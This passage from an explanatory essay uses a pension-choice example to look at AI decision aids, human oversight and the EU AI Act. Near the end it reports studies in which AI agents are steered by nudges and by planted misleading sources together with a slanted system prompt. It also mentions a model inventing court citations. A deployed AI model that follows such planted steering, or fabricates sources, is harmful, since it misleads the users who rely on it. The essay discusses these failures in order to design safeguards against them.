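Added time is the easiest drawback to measure. Twenty extra seconds are well worth it for a decision whose effects last thirty years, but the same delay on every question would make the chatbot too slow to be useful. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) recommends evaluative AI for decisions with medium or high stakes, where someone is accountable for the result and has time to explore.

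Ruth's original problem was choice overload. One argument for and one against each of the twelve funds would give her 24 arguments to read and weigh. A short list is better, but whoever shortens it makes part of the decision for her. One solution is to let Ruth set the rule, such as "show me the three cheapest funds that hold shares from around the world", and have ordinary software apply it to the scheme's own data.

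False balance is harder to avoid. A system that must argue both sides will do so even when one is plainly wrong, and language models can argue persuasively for false claims. Suppose Ruth asks whether she should move her pension to a man who telephoned and guaranteed her 15% a year. Listing arguments for and against would make this look like a matter of taste. The chatbot should tell her that the offer looks like a fraud and that she should not send the money.

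Nobody seems to have measured how much false balance such interfaces produce in ordinary use, or how often a chatbot's alternatives all share the same slant. Users would find either fault hard to notice, because two columns or three funds look balanced whatever they contain.

A single answer is therefore the better design when the evidence clearly supports it, when a delay is dangerous, or when a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse. It is also better when one option beats another in every respect. If two of Ruth's funds hold the same shares and one charges six times as much, presenting the expensive one as an alternative misleads her. Alternatives are most useful when the right choice depends on something about Ruth that the chatbot hasn't found out, or on how she weighs one benefit against another. For her pension, asking a few questions and then offering two or three funds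 that really differ would probably serve her better than offering one fund or all twelve.

### Approving a finished recommendation

Human-in-the-loop designs usually have a person approve the decision at the end. The chatbot fills in Ruth's form and she presses "confirm", or the pension scheme employs an adviser who signs off each recommendation. Their approval is required, but they may contribute almost nothing to the decision. Fluent recommendations seldom look wrong, and the person may check only for that instead of comparing several funds, as they would if they were choosing one themselves.

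Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is typically unintentional. Time pressure, interfaces that make it easy to accept an answer, and organisations that treat the AI as an authority all contribute to it. Skill alone doesn't prevent it. They mention lawyers who submitted a court brief containing six cases that a language model had invented, although checking citations is part of a lawyer's job.

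Suppose the scheme's adviser receives 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day, which gives her less than two and a half minutes for each. If one in fifty is bad, she can be right 98% of the time by approving everything, so her record will look excellent whether or not she reads them. Her employer could test whether she does by planting some bad recommendations, as Ghosh and colleagues did with their drafts, and counting how many she rejects.

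Ben Green, a researcher on technology policy, examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that the evidence suggests people can't provide the oversight these policies expect. He also argues that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable, because a government can point to the human reviewer, who then takes the blame for the system's mistakes. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The plan would then need public review and approval.

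Human reviewers can catch some errors, and people affected by a decision need someone to appeal to. These are fair reasons to add review to a system that already works well, but Green objects to using review to justify adopting a system that doesn't. A weak reviewer can also do harm if everyone else stops checking because she has signed off.

Real review needs at least four things:

- **Time.** The adviser needs long enough to compare the recommended fund with others, and her workload has to allow for the difficult cases.
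- **Skill.** She has to understand charges and risk well enough to recognise a bad fund, and keep practising on cases without the AI.
- **Independent information.** She needs the scheme's own table of charges and Ruth's circumstances. The chatbot's own explanation isn't a substitute, since it may leave out what drove the recommendation.
- **Power to refuse.** She must be able to reject a recommendation without missing a target or having to justify herself more than she would for approving it.

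Ruth has the most power to refuse, because it is her money, but she is short of time, skill and information. The adviser may have the skill and information but lack the time and the freedom to say no. A "confirm" button gives neither of them any of these things.

### What the EU requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight. It applies only to "high-risk" systems, which are those used in certain regulated products and those used for listed purposes in eight areas, including education, employment, credit scoring, policing and migration. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

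- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Article 26 also requires organisations using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

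These rules cover skill and the power to refuse fairly well, but they don't set a minimum time per case or a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. Staying aware of overreliance is also a weak safeguard, because general warnings had little effect in some of the experiments on disclosure.

The duties have not yet taken effect. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the amending regulation postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes, without changing the oversight duty itself. For AI in regulated products, the date is August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and complains that the amendments mostly delay them.

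Ruth's chatbot would probably fall outside Article 14 even then. The list covers AI that assesses whether people are creditworthy or prices their life or health insurance, but not AI that recommends pension funds.

### When an AI agent does the choosing

Ruth may soon skip the conversation and tell an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, to find a good fund and move her money there. The agent would visit comparison sites and fill in the forms. The choice architecture of those sites would influence the agent, and Ruth might never see it.

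In *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences), Cherep (2026) reports that leading models respond far more strongly to nudges than people do. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) explain the method in a preliminary version, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*. Eight models played a game that people had played in an earlier experiment. The player chooses one of several baskets, each containing prizes of different values. The contents start out hidden, and the player loses points for each number they uncover.

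People chose one basket 88% of the time when the game offered it as the default, and 51% of the time when it didn't. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku chose the default every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose it about as often as people did. In another version, the game began by recommending a basket and revealing its largest number. People took this suggestion 37% of the time, while the models took it between 62% and 99% of the time, and all of the models ended with fewer points than people did.

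Sensitivity to a nudge can also help. The default was the basket with the most prizes, so players who accepted it usually did well, and both people and models earned more when the game offered a default. But the models also followed nudges towards worse baskets. These models are now old, and in the published study some newer reasoning models come closer to human sensitivity, but they do so inconsistently and use a lot of computing. A fund company that marks its own product "suggested" might therefore influence Ruth's agent more than it would influence Ruth.

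Labels are a milder influence than corrupted evidence. *The Illusion of Choice*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested a system that looks up documents before it answers. The researchers planted misleading sources and used the system prompt to make the model slant its presentation of the evidence. They then used invented cases with known right answers to compare people who used the system with AI agents that decided on someone's behalf.

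The manipulation cut people's accuracy by up to 50 percentage points and the agents' accuracy by up to 28. After seeing new evidence, agents corrected their first decision 93% of the time, compared with 40% for people. But agents were worse at telling whether manipulation had occurred. They reported it in 48% of cases where there was none, while people did so in 30%. Even after disclosure, only 60% of the people who had used the manipulated system recognised what had happened.

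These results are consistent with the finding on nudges, because an agent may weigh documents better than a tired person and still give too much weight to the word "default". Being ready to change its decision doesn't make an agent safe either, because the next piece of evidence could also be false. And if an agent flags half of all honest sources, Ruth will soon learn to ignore its warnings.

Delegation may also make people's choices more alike. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) reports that using language models as personal agents makes a person's choices less distinctive and less varied. Personalising the agent can make this worse, because it may keep picking the most likely option from the person's usual range. If Ruth's agent has learned that she is cautious, it may keep choosing cautious funds long after her circumstances have changed.

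Asking her to approve the agent's choice at the end has every weakness of human review, and she has even less information to judge by because she hasn't seen the sites the agent visited. She would have more control if she set limits before it started, such as a maximum charge of 0.5% and no transfer that she couldn't reverse within a month. The pension provider's own software should enforce those limits, because a website that can influence the agent might also get it to ignore them.
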